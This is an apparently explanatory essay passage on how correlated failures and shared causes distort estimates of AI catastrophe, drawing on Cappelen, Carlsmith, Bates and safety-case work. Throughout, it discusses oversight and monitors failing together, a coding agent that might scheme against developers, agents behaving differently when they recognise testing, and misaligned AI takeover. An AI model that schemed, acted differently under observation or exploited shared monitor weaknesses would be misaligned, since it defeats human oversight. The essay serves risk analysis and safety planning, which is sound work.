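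Defenders can't rely on finding every gap first. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one a year. Anderson gives defenders who test for 10 million hours a 10 percent chance of having found the same flaw, but his assumptions imply only 1 percent.

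Defenders have ways out of this trap. A single repair may remove a whole class of flaws, and engineers can sometimes make the critical part of a system small enough that they can find all its flaws. *The worst truism in information security* criticizes the idea that defenders must leave no flaws for an attacker to find. Layers can force an attacker to combine several flaws, and detection limits the time available to exploit them.

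Tests could help settle the dispute for a particular set of safeguards. Evaluators could give attacking AI systems different amounts of information about the safeguards, then measure how often they get through and how many failed attempts go unnoticed. If well-informed attackers usually succeed while uninformed ones usually get caught, the safeguards depend heavily on secrecy. If even well-informed attackers fail, the safeguards are strong without it. Running the tests with and without the limits on the attackers' abilities would show how much those limits contribute. The results would apply only to attackers about as capable as those tested, so evaluators would have to repeat the tests for stronger models.

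Developers can also try to avoid creating an adversary at all. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares AI safety with computer security, where the attackers already exist, and points out that AI designers are trying to keep the system itself from becoming one. If they succeed, failures of containment go back to being accidents. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a system is hostile and certain to find the gap, and otherwise the safeguards fail 0.1 percent of the time. The total risk is then

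0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051

Almost all of the risk comes from the chance of hostility, so halving that chance would nearly halve the risk. Halving the accident rate would hardly change it.

### Safe for thousands of years

Even safeguards that work well in any one year may fail eventually. Cappelen and colleagues make three claims that together suggest oversight is unlikely to protect people from extremely powerful, misaligned AI systems for as long as a few thousand years.

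They call the first *bottlenecking*. Safeguards depend at some point on something fallible, such as a shutdown switch, a person watching for trouble or a programmer who wrote the monitoring code. A bottleneck that every safeguard shares, like the logging software in the earlier example, sets a minimum risk that extra layers can't remove.

Under the second claim, the *perfection barrier*, surviving for so long requires almost perfect safety. If the risk is 0.1 percent each year and the years are independent, the probability of disaster within 1,000 years is

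1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63 percent. For a 90 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 9,500, and for 3,000 years about 1 in 28,500.

*AI Safety*, an earlier paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, introduced the three claims and gives another reason why such precision is difficult. It compares the task to darts, where hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target at all. A powerful system, however, can do great damage without aiming at anything.

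The third claim, *equilibrium fluctuation*, is that danger will sometimes outpace safety even if safety is usually ahead. A new capability may appear before anyone knows how to control it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that over a long enough period, these episodes will add up to a high probability of destruction.

They also expect success to encourage further risks, because developers have a reason to make AI systems more powerful as long as the systems stay safe. The earlier paper goes further and argues that safeguards could be harmful. A climber who is certain to fall is better off falling from four feet, so giving her chalk that helps her climb higher is a mistake. Similarly, safeguards that postpone the first AI disaster could make it worse, because AI will be more powerful by then. This argument depends on failure being certain, or nearly so. It doesn't hold if safeguards have a good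 chance of preventing disaster altogether, or if people use the extra time to improve them.

### When the danger is uncertain but lasting

The 63 percent figure depends on treating the years as independent. Cappelen and colleagues say only that small risks tend to accumulate if they are "not perfectly correlated", but the total also depends on how strong the correlation is. Surviving for 1,000 years requires 1,000 conditions to hold, one for each year, and positive correlation makes it more likely that they all do.

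Suppose nobody knows whether a method of oversight has a permanent flaw. With equal odds, the yearly risk is either zero or 0.2 percent, and it never changes. The risk in the first year is still 0.1 percent, but the risk over 1,000 years is now

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.43

| Period | Risk of 0.1% every year | Either zero or 0.2% every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 9.1% |
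| 1,000 years | 63% | 43% |
| 3,000 years | 95% | just under 50% |

The uncertainty makes little difference over a decade or even a century. Over longer periods, it limits the total risk to 50 percent, the chance that the flaw exists. Each safe year is also some evidence that there is no flaw. After 1,000 safe years, the chance of a flaw falls from 50 to 12 percent, and the risk for the following year falls from 0.1 to about 0.02 percent.

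A total risk of 43 percent is still very high, and it averages two very different futures. If the flaw exists, the risk over 1,000 years is 86 percent. Finding the flaw early enough to repair it would therefore be worth far more than one might expect from a yearly risk of 0.1 percent.

### Will the risk fall?

Another objection is that safety methods may improve, perhaps with help from AI, so that the risk falls over time. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, the total risk stays below 10 percent however long people run AI systems.

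If risk fell more slowly, the total would have no such limit. Anderson describes a model in which software's failure rate is inversely proportional to testing time, so ten times as much testing cuts the rate to a tenth. Suppose AI risk followed the same pattern, at 1 percent in the first year, 0.5 percent in the second and 0.33 percent in the third. The total risk would keep rising, though very slowly, reaching 2.9 percent after 10 years, 5.1 percent after 100 and 7.2 percent after 1,000. Anderson adds that real software may not improve even this much, because developers can add faults with new code as fast as testers remove the old ones.

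Cappelen and colleagues answer the hope that AI will help make AI safe with the idea of equilibrium fluctuation. Suppose safety normally keeps the risk near zero, but every 50 years a new capability outpaces safety and brings a 2 percent chance of disaster. Over 1,000 years, twenty such episodes give a total risk of 33 percent. But if each episode is only half as dangerous as the one before, the total is about 4 percent. Fluctuation therefore makes disaster likely only if later episodes remain dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues expect this because AI could keep growing more powerful and old safeguards may not work on new systems.

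In their replies to critics, they also consider having each aligned system test the safety of a more capable successor. They consider it an open question whether this will keep working as AI improves. The method would be another conjunction if one bad handover were enough to spoil all the later ones.

A small yearly risk is also politically awkward, because no particular year looks like the time to stop. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a similar problem about harm that builds up gradually. If each year of AI development adds only a little danger, a government that waits until the danger is serious enough might never act. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a sensible rule would also count how this year's decisions affect later years. AI becomes harder to remove as people build it more deeply into the economy, so a year with little immediate danger can still commit them to many more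 years of risk.

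## How estimates of catastrophic risk treat dependence

Most published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no separate term for dependence. Each is a product of probabilities, one for each stage, so any dependence between stages has to be included in those probabilities. Readers can easily check the multiplication, but they can't tell from the numbers alone whether the author considered dependence.

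### Four chances to survive

Cappelen and colleagues estimate P(doom) from their four routes to survival: scientific barriers (a "technical plateau"), a ban, alignment and oversight. Doom requires all four to fail, so they use the chain rule:

P(doom) = P(no plateau) × P(no ban | no plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau or ban) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads, and tosses the next coin only if the last one landed tails. To show how much the result can vary, they invent five people with different views. Each percentage below is the chance that a route works if the routes above it have failed.

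| Route | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures because each route faces serious obstacles, and they conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5 percent. They point out that someone who gives the first two routes a combined 80 percent chance must still give the last two more than 75 percent to keep the risk under 5 percent.

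The paper contains two slips, neither of which affects that conclusion. A sixth character gives each route a 5 to 25 percent chance, and the paper prints the resulting risk as roughly 24 to 81 percent. The range should be 32 to 81 percent, because 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. A lower end of 24 percent would need a 30 percent chance for each route. The paper also says that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of doom. Their chances of survival are 99.99 and 34 percent, which differ by a factor of about three.

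The chain rule allows for any dependence between the routes, but whoever supplies the probabilities has the hard task of accounting for it. The moderate optimist gives alignment a 50 percent chance. The formula requires this to be the chance that alignment succeeds in a world that has met no scientific barrier and has failed to ban dangerous research.

Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four routes "structurally independent". Money and talent make a technical plateau unlikely, competition makes a ban unlikely, conflicts between AI and human goals threaten alignment, and bottlenecks limit oversight. But different challenges can share a cause. The competition that makes a ban unlikely also leaves developers less time for alignment and less reason to pay for oversight.

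Suppose, for illustration, that a technical plateau has a 50 percent chance whatever people do, while the other three routes depend on how careful the world is. A careful world and a careless one are equally likely. Taken alone, every route has a 50 percent chance in every row of this table, and only the gap between the two worlds changes:

| Chance that each of the three routes works in a careful world | Chance in a careless world | P(doom) |
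|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 60% | 40% | 7% |
| 80% | 20% | 13% |
| 95% | 5% | 21% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% |

In the third row, the correct inputs to the formula are 50 percent for a ban, 32 percent for alignment and 24 percent for oversight, because each failure is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the next route less likely to succeed. Using 50 percent for all three assumes that the routes have no shared cause, even though it may look neutral.

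### What the critics would change

The journal that published *AI Survival Stories* also printed several commentaries and a reply, and other philosophers have responded elsewhere. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but finds a link between alignment and oversight. People will probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and such methods work only if the AI doing the overseeing is aligned. Grossi starts with 50 percent for every route and supposes that half of oversight's chance comes from these methods. If alignment has failed they are useless, so oversight's chance falls to 25 percent:

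0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.094

P(doom) rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent, an increase of half, though Grossi calls it roughly a third. A further refinement accounts for oversight methods that depend on a ban. If oversight's chance of success comes equally from methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither, only a third of that chance remains after alignment and a ban have both failed, and P(doom) is 10.4 percent.

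Cappelen and colleagues defined their 50 percent as the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, so in principle it needs no correction. Grossi's example shows how easily someone could forget that condition and supply the chance that oversight works in general. The size of the correction is less certain, because it depends on Grossi's further assumption that aligned AI would always provide working oversight. If alignment has a 50 percent chance and always brings working oversight, those cases account for all of oversight's overall 50 percent chance. Oversight then never works when alignment fails, and P(doom) is 12.5 percent.

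An attempt at one route can also change the chances of another. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads to a push for a ban and that funding for AI research runs out. AI becomes extremely powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself, leaving people with outdated tools for controlling it. The AI might also treat humans as a threat because they tried to prevent its existence. In the formula, "no ban" covers both this world and one where nobody tried for a ban. If oversight has a 40 percent chance of working where nobody tried and a 20 percent chance after a failed ban, the right figure depends on how likely each case is. A failed ban could also improve the chances of oversight working if researchers used the extra time well.

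Leonard Dung, who worked with Mai on the comparison of the seven alignment techniques, worries about survival stories that the list leaves out, because a risk estimate that overlooks them will be too high. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), he gives the example of a "multipolar" world with many superhuman AI systems. Some or all of them might be misaligned and beyond human control, but none could take over because the others would stop it.

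Adding a fifth route called "everything else" doesn't help much, because Dung sees no way to estimate the probability of scenarios nobody has thought of. Grossi shows that the risk estimate could depend heavily on this guess. Giving "everything else" a 50 percent chance halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1 percent. If "everything else" contains four separate routes, each with a 50 percent chance, the risk falls to 0.4 percent.

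Dung argues that the survival-story method gives an upper limit on P(doom). The traditional method, which adds up the probabilities of specific ways AI could cause a disaster, gives a lower limit because it may overlook some of them. If someone's lower limit is higher than their upper limit, at least one estimate must be wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept multipolar worlds as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper limit in principle, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party. The list is never complete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

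However, an estimate is an upper limit only if its probabilities are right, and overlooking a shared cause makes the result too low. In the earlier example, where the chance was 80 percent in one kind of world and 20 percent in the other, the true risk was 13 percent, but someone who ignored the shared cause would calculate 6.25 percent. Suppose that person also overlooked a fifth route, which has a 30 percent chance of working after the other four fail. The true risk is then about 9 percent, still above the supposed upper limit of 6.25 percent.

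Dependence also matters in the multipolar scenario. Cappelen and colleagues give a simple model in which many AI systems are safer than one. If a single superintelligence has, say, a 60 percent chance of being aligned, humanity has a 60 percent chance of survival. If there are many systems, about 60 percent of them will be aligned, and if they bargain with the rest, humanity survives with about 60 percent of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues note several weaknesses, including that the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might destroy humanity easily, and the aligned ones might be less capable. The model also assumes that each system is aligned or misaligned independently of the others. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, there is a 60 percent chance that all the systems are aligned and a 40 percent chance that none are, so having many systems adds no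 protection.

Vredenburgh questions whether one working route is enough. Banks can become more fragile for years without anyone noticing, until a shock brings many of them down, even if no powerful bank set out to wreck the economy. AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in a similar way without ever becoming extremely powerful, so a technical plateau might not end the danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they wouldn't count a world as a technical plateau if weaker systems caused extinction there over hundreds of years. This definition protects the formula from the objection, but it should also lower the probability of a plateau, which must now rule out slow damage from modest systems as well as a takeover by powerful ones.

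The dispute over alignment could matter more than any of these links. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that the paper gives no good reason to reject a 90 percent chance that alignment succeeds. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but this doesn't show that they will destroy humanity, and AI systems might likewise want some power without putting it above everything else. If alignment does have a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the first two routes have failed, P(doom) can't exceed 10 percent, whatever the links between the other routes. Even with the pessimist's figures for the other three routes, it is 7.3 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never called alignment extremely unlikely, and that countries deter one another partly because their power is comparable, which may not be true of people and a superintelligence.

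### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, took the opposite approach in an April 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He split catastrophe into six premises that must all hold by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

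| Premise | Probability if the premises above it hold |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
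| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Dung treats this as a lower limit, since AI could also cause a catastrophe after 2070 or in some other way. It is inconsistent with the strong optimist's estimate of a 0.01 percent risk over the next few thousand years.

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10 percent without publishing new figures for each premise. One reason to go higher was dependence between the fourth and fifth premises. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* prints Nate Soares's criticisms with Carlsmith's answers, in which he wrote that he was thinking about revising the fifth premise to reflect a stronger correlation with the fourth. An AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to take over completely. Raising the fifth premise's probability from 40 to 60 percent would increase the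 total to 7.7 percent. Reaching 10 percent through this change alone would require raising it to about 78 percent.

Soares's own estimate was far higher. He gave 85, 95 and 95 percent to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument, which multiply to 77 percent. His quick guesses for the six-premise version multiplied to about 69 percent. He took the gap as a sign that he too had not fully allowed for the links between stages, and said his real estimate was higher than either figure.

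Soares suspected that the 5 percent came mainly from the way Carlsmith had split the question. Someone who gives about 50 percent to each premise will get 1.6 percent with six premises and 12.5 percent with three, whatever the subject, and 5 percent lies between the two. Carlsmith had added a positive version of his argument, which lists the ways that humanity could avoid catastrophe. But Soares pointed out that any one of those ways is enough, so this version is the same calculation turned around and can't reveal a bias in it. He wanted a list of things that must all go right, and offered an example:

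- humanity has at least 20 years to prepare
- alignment turns out to be fairly easy
- researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it.

Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which Soares offered only as an illustration, would give a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

Carlsmith answered that some claims require several things to happen and others don't, so how a claim is split into conditions should depend on its subject. Being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery, for example, requires three unlikely events. Soares's three conditions aren't strictly necessary, because humanity might survive with less than 20 years' warning, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity has, say, a 20 percent chance of surviving when at least one of the conditions fails, its overall chance is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38 percent. Carlsmith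 also said he meant his positive version to counter a framing effect, in which people give any claim a low probability because skepticism seems virtuous.

He agreed that a shared cause can link the stages, and proposed making that cause a premise. If Donald Trump's skill as a campaigner explains why he might pass every stage of a primary race, a forecaster should estimate that skill directly. For AI, Carlsmith suggested asking whether AGI will arrive by 2070, and then whether Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right that it would very probably mean doom. Suppose the answers are 65 and 25 percent, and the chance of doom after AGI arrives is 90 percent if MIRI is right and 2 percent if it is wrong. The total is

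0.65 × (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 0.156

Almost all of this 15.6 percent depends on one judgment about whether MIRI's picture of the world is right. Splitting the path to disaster into more stages would not make that judgment easier.

Carlsmith doubted that all the stages are linked in reality. For instance, the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when AGI arrives or how well society responds. A forecaster's beliefs about these things can still be linked, because one general outlook may shape them all.

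Reviews of Carlsmith's report provide a little evidence of such outlooks. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, the reviewers' estimates differed by about six orders of magnitude, even though they all used his framework. A LessWrong user found mostly positive correlations between their answers for different premises, so reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give high probabilities to others. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps, for example, might expect both that alignment will be hard and that a takeover will succeed. But there were only about ten reviews, and the user thought the result deserved almost no trust. A reliable correlation would show that combining the reviewers' answers one premise at a time could be a mistake, but it wouldn't show that the events themselves are linked.

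### Averaging experts stage by stage

Suppose a disaster requires three stages. One expert gives each stage a probability of 90 percent, and another gives each 10 percent. Averaging their answers for each stage gives 50 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives a total risk of 12.5 percent. But the first expert's total is 72.9 percent and the second's is 0.1 percent, which average to 36.5 percent.

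If exactly one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, 36.5 percent is correct. The other method goes wrong by using 0.5 for every stage, even though each stage that happens makes the pessimist more likely to be right. The first stage has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, the pessimist is 90 percent likely to be right, so the second stage has a probability of 0.82. If that happens too, the third has a probability of 0.89. By the chain rule, multiplying the three gives 36.5 percent again.

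*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's 2022 entry in a forecasting contest, uses a method that runs into this problem. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, to estimate the probability of each stage of Carlsmith's argument, assuming somebody builds AGI. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer for the first stage, another person's for the second, and so on, and multiply them. It did this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the combinations and at least 50 percent in about 5 percent of them. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and gave 1.6 percent as the best single estimate.

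The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilizations. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but an empty sky would be no surprise. In the same way, an average risk of 10 percent might come from many possible worlds that are safe and a few that are very dangerous. Bates concluded that finding out which kind of world we live in could be more useful than refining the average, and that the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

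But random mixing creates many of those safe worlds. Choosing one of the two experts' answers for each of the three stages gives eight combinations. Two use the same expert throughout, and the other six mix the two experts' answers, so neither expert believes them. Four of the eight give a risk below 1 percent, because two small numbers are enough to make the product tiny, however large the third is.

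Critics raised this objection, and Bates responded with figures that make it possible to measure the effect:

| How the answers are combined | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different people mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Keeping each person's answers together gives an estimate nearly twice the simple average. Bates had warned in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but found only modest correlations in the survey, mostly involving the question of how hard alignment is. A version with four stages instead of six gave similar results. Bates therefore thought the remaining error was too small to overturn the conclusion.

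The type of average makes a bigger difference than the mixing. The geometric mean of odds gives very small estimates much more influence than a simple average does. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. For risks of 50 and 0.1 percent, the simple average is about 25 percent, while the geometric mean of odds corresponds to a risk of about 3 percent.

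Commenters cited two large comparisons in which the geometric mean of odds did better at combining forecasts. The simple average is better for betting on an outcome when the risk depends on which world we live in. If two worlds are equally likely, with risks of 50 and 0.1 percent, about 250 of 1,000 such cases would end in disaster, so a bettor should use 25 percent. Bates presents the results as a range of worlds we might live in, so the simple average is the natural choice. With each person's answers kept together, it gives 17.3 percent, close to the 18.7 percent that Bates set out to correct.

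Another commenter pointed out that the same method would probably produce a high estimate of doom if the survey had asked about things that must all go right. If the three stages in the two-expert example were conditions for survival, mixing the experts' answers would give an average survival chance of 12.5 percent, or a risk of 87.5 percent. Keeping each expert's answers together would give a risk of 63.5 percent. Mixing answers stage by stage lowers the average probability of whichever outcome needs every stage, if people who give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to the others.

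Dividing one probability by another can also hide dependence between events. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses public forecasts to estimate a 17 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. It then divides by 65 percent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2070, and gets a 26 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. The division is valid only if AGI arrives by 2070 in every case that ends in catastrophe. If AGI arrived after 2070 in a quarter of those cases, the correct figure would be about 20 percent.

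### Safety cases

A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know about that system, not humanity's chances over thousands of years. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases have their own dependence problem because they often give several arguments for the same conclusion.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method in which analysts start with their confidence in each piece of evidence and work up to the main claim. They also look for "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail. They can combine alternative arguments to gain confidence, as long as this reduces the number of assumptions the conclusion depends on.

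The last condition is where dependence enters. Suppose one argument says that a coding agent has no harmful goals, and a second says that a monitor would stop it if it had. Each argument needs one assumption of its own and one that they share: that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use. If each of these three assumptions is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others, each argument is sound with probability 0.81. Treating the arguments as independent gives a 96.4 percent chance that at least one is sound. The correct figure is

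0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.891

or 89 percent, so the chance that both arguments are unsound is three times as high as it seemed. Adding more arguments that rely on the same tests can never raise the figure above 90 percent. If the developer instead finds evidence for the monitor that doesn't depend on how the agent behaves in tests, the second argument is sound with probability 0.9 and the chance that at least one is sound rises to 98 percent.

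*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* applies the method to a coding agent that might scheme against its developers and to the future superintelligence described by Yudkowsky and Soares. The method is easier to apply to the coding agent, because analysts can list most of the ways the agent could cause harm and find plausible ways to block them. The superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so the list of assumptions is uncertain, and two arguments about it could share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

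In their own accounts of their safeguards, AI companies explain more about how the layers fit together than about how often they fail together. OpenAI's description of its layers, for example, gives no probability of a joint failure. Anthropic came closer to testing for joint failure when it checked which other safeguards would have stopped its models' break-ins. Such results bear directly on the conditional probabilities that a risk estimate needs. Three incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they showed that one monitor shared a weakness with the model it monitored.

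### Putting dependence into the model

AI risk modelers want estimates to make this kind of uncertainty explicit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that there is little historical data on advanced AI, and that lab tests are unlikely to settle how systems will behave outside the lab or interact with one another. It recommends tracing the causal path from each hazard to the harm it could cause, then estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is.

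Tracing the causes of failures makes shared causes easier to find, much as a fault tree does. If a model only gives a filter and a monitor separate failure rates, it doesn't show whether they fail together. Including the event "the agent recognizes that it is being tested" lets researchers link it to both failures, and they can then try to measure how often it happens. How much this helps depends on whether the model includes the right events. If the scenarios overlap, adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice.

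*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on these methods, finds that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk still express uncertainty through discussion and contrasting scenarios, and few use an explicit probability model. Experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them. According to the report, this makes it hard to use the analyses to set limits on acceptable risk or to choose between safety measures.

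The survival stories show why a limit would be hard to apply. In the example with careful and careless worlds, each route had a 50 percent chance throughout, yet P(doom) ranged from 6 to 25 percent. If a government set the acceptable risk at 10 percent, two analysts could agree on the chance of every route taken alone and still disagree about whether the plan passes. With an explicit model, they would at least have to state how strongly they think the routes are linked. They could then look for evidence on this, or report the result as a range.

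## Where to add strength: the weakest condition or a new kind of safeguard

Suppose a government, company or charity can fund only one improvement to an AI safety plan. The best choice depends on whether the plan needs every part to work or only one of them.

### When every condition must hold

Let P be the chance that all the conditions hold, and pᵢ the chance that condition i holds. If the conditions are independent, P/pᵢ is the chance that all the others hold. Raising pᵢ by a small amount d therefore raises P by

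d × P/pᵢ

P is the same whichever condition improves, so a one-point gain is worth most where pᵢ is lowest. If three conditions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, all of them hold with probability 0.216. Adding five percentage points to one condition gives these results:

| Condition improved | Chance that all three hold | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 22.8% | 1.2 points |
| 80% to 85% | 23.0% | 1.4 points |
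| 30% to 35% | 25.2% | 3.6 points |

The weakest condition may also be the hardest to improve. In this example, adding one point to it helps the plan as much as adding three points to the strongest condition. If a point on the weakest condition costs more than three times as much as a point on the strongest, the money is better spent on the strongest. But even perfecting the strongest condition would raise the plan's chance of success only to 24 percent.

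In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of an AI policy think tank argues that political will is the weak condition today. The best-rated AI company scores 35 percent on a safety rating, while a company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 percent. Yet the United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate. The think tank's head points out a conflict of interest, since the think tank itself does advocacy.

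Political will is also hard to change. The same essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods known, shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay recommends repeating the message through several independent people.

How much others already spend matters too. According to *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, far more money goes into making a race to superintelligence safer than into stopping the race. Extra money might therefore do more good if spent on stopping the race, even if a halt is unlikely.

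The formula assumes independence. More generally, how much the plan gains from improving one condition depends on how likely the other conditions are to hold in the cases where the improvement makes a difference. In the earlier model with a 30 percent chance of a competent world, raising one of three conditions from 20 to 30 percent in the incompetent world adds 7 percentage points to that condition's overall chance but 0.3 points to the plan's. Raising it from 95 to 100 percent in the competent world adds 1.5 points to the condition's overall chance and 1.4 to the plan's, because the other conditions usually hold there.

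### When one safeguard is enough

Suppose a company's safeguards miss 1 percent of dangerous cases, and it can add either a new filter or an outside auditor. The filter fails in 5 percent of all dangerous cases, but in 90 percent of those that the existing safeguards miss. The auditor fails in 40 percent of cases, whether or not the other safeguards have failed. The remaining risk is

- with the filter: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent
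- with the auditor: 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent.

Out of 10,000 dangerous cases, the existing safeguards miss 100. Tested separately on all 10,000, the filter would stop 9,500 and the auditor 6,000. But of the 100 missed cases, the filter would stop only 10 and the auditor 60, so the auditor is the better addition.

To see this in advance, the company has to test both options on cases its current safeguards miss. Finding 100 such cases takes about 10,000 trials. The ranking also reverses if the other safeguards are absent, for example because somebody has stolen the model. The filter alone leaves a risk of 5 percent, and the auditor alone leaves 40 percent.

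If safeguards fail independently, taking one percentage point off an existing safeguard's failure rate helps most when that safeguard is already the best one. Suppose two safeguards fail 40 and 5 percent of the time, so that both fail in 2 percent of cases. Taking one point off the 40 percent lowers the joint rate to 1.95 percent, while taking one point off the 5 percent lowers it to 1.6 percent. But one point is a fifth of the better safeguard's failures, which may be very hard to remove. Halving either failure rate halves the joint rate, so it makes more sense to compare what each halving would take.

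### A second route to the weakest condition

A plan that needs several conditions can have more than one way to meet each of them. If a backup works in a share r of the cases where the main route fails, the condition's chance rises from pᵢ to

pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × r

With r at 0.4, a backup for the 30 percent condition in the earlier example raises that condition's probability to 58 percent and the whole plan's from 22 to 42 percent. An equally good backup for the 90 percent condition raises the plan's probability only to 23 percent, because it is seldom needed.

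*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends building whole plans this way. It counts eight conditions that Google DeepMind's plan needs, and praises the places where the plan has alternatives. For instance, an early AI could help align later ones if developers can align it, if they can easily spot its misalignment, or if the work doesn't require an aligned AI. A broad plan would contain one action that needs condition A, another that works without A but needs B, and a third that works without either but needs C. Such a plan can still work if any two of these conditions fail.

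Splitting a budget across three routes may leave all of them underfunded and bad. Suppose one route has a 50 percent chance of success with the whole budget behind it. Splitting the budget three ways is better only if each route keeps at least a 21 percent chance. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 58 percent if each has a 25 percent chance, but 39 percent if each has a 15 percent chance. These figures assume the routes succeed or fail independently, so routes that tend to fail together would each need a higher chance.

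### Plans for different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt's plans A to D prepare for different amounts of political will. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, without predicting that it will happen. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports Eli Lifland's estimates of how well each plan would work if people tried it from early 2029, along with the range of odds that five of the scenario's authors give for each plan actually happening:

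| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China slow down and verify each other's compliance | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation buys time | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
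| D | Developers race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Greenblatt is more optimistic about Plan D and puts its risk of takeover at about 45 percent. He has since raised his estimate for Plan A from 7 percent to about 19 percent.

The world ends up with only one of these levels of political will, so the plans are not redundant safeguards. The overall chance of avoiding takeover is therefore an average of the plans' success rates, weighted by how likely each level is. Suppose Plan D has a 40 percent chance of happening. Research that raised its success rate by 10 points would add 4 points to the overall chance. Advocacy that made Plan A 10 points more likely, at Plan D's expense, would add 0.1 × (72 − 25), or 4.7 points. On these figures, the choice depends mostly on which improvement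 is easier to achieve.

Preparing for Plan D might mean helping a few employees who have little influence. *Ten people on the inside* argues that ten thoughtful staff with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk from their company. People outside the company could do research in a form those employees can use.

Plan C gives a company more room to change course. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a version by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company improves its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over safety research. It then pauses, uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and hands the research to them. If rivals depend on stealing its models, the company can slow down earlier and lose almost none of its lead, because its rivals slow down too.

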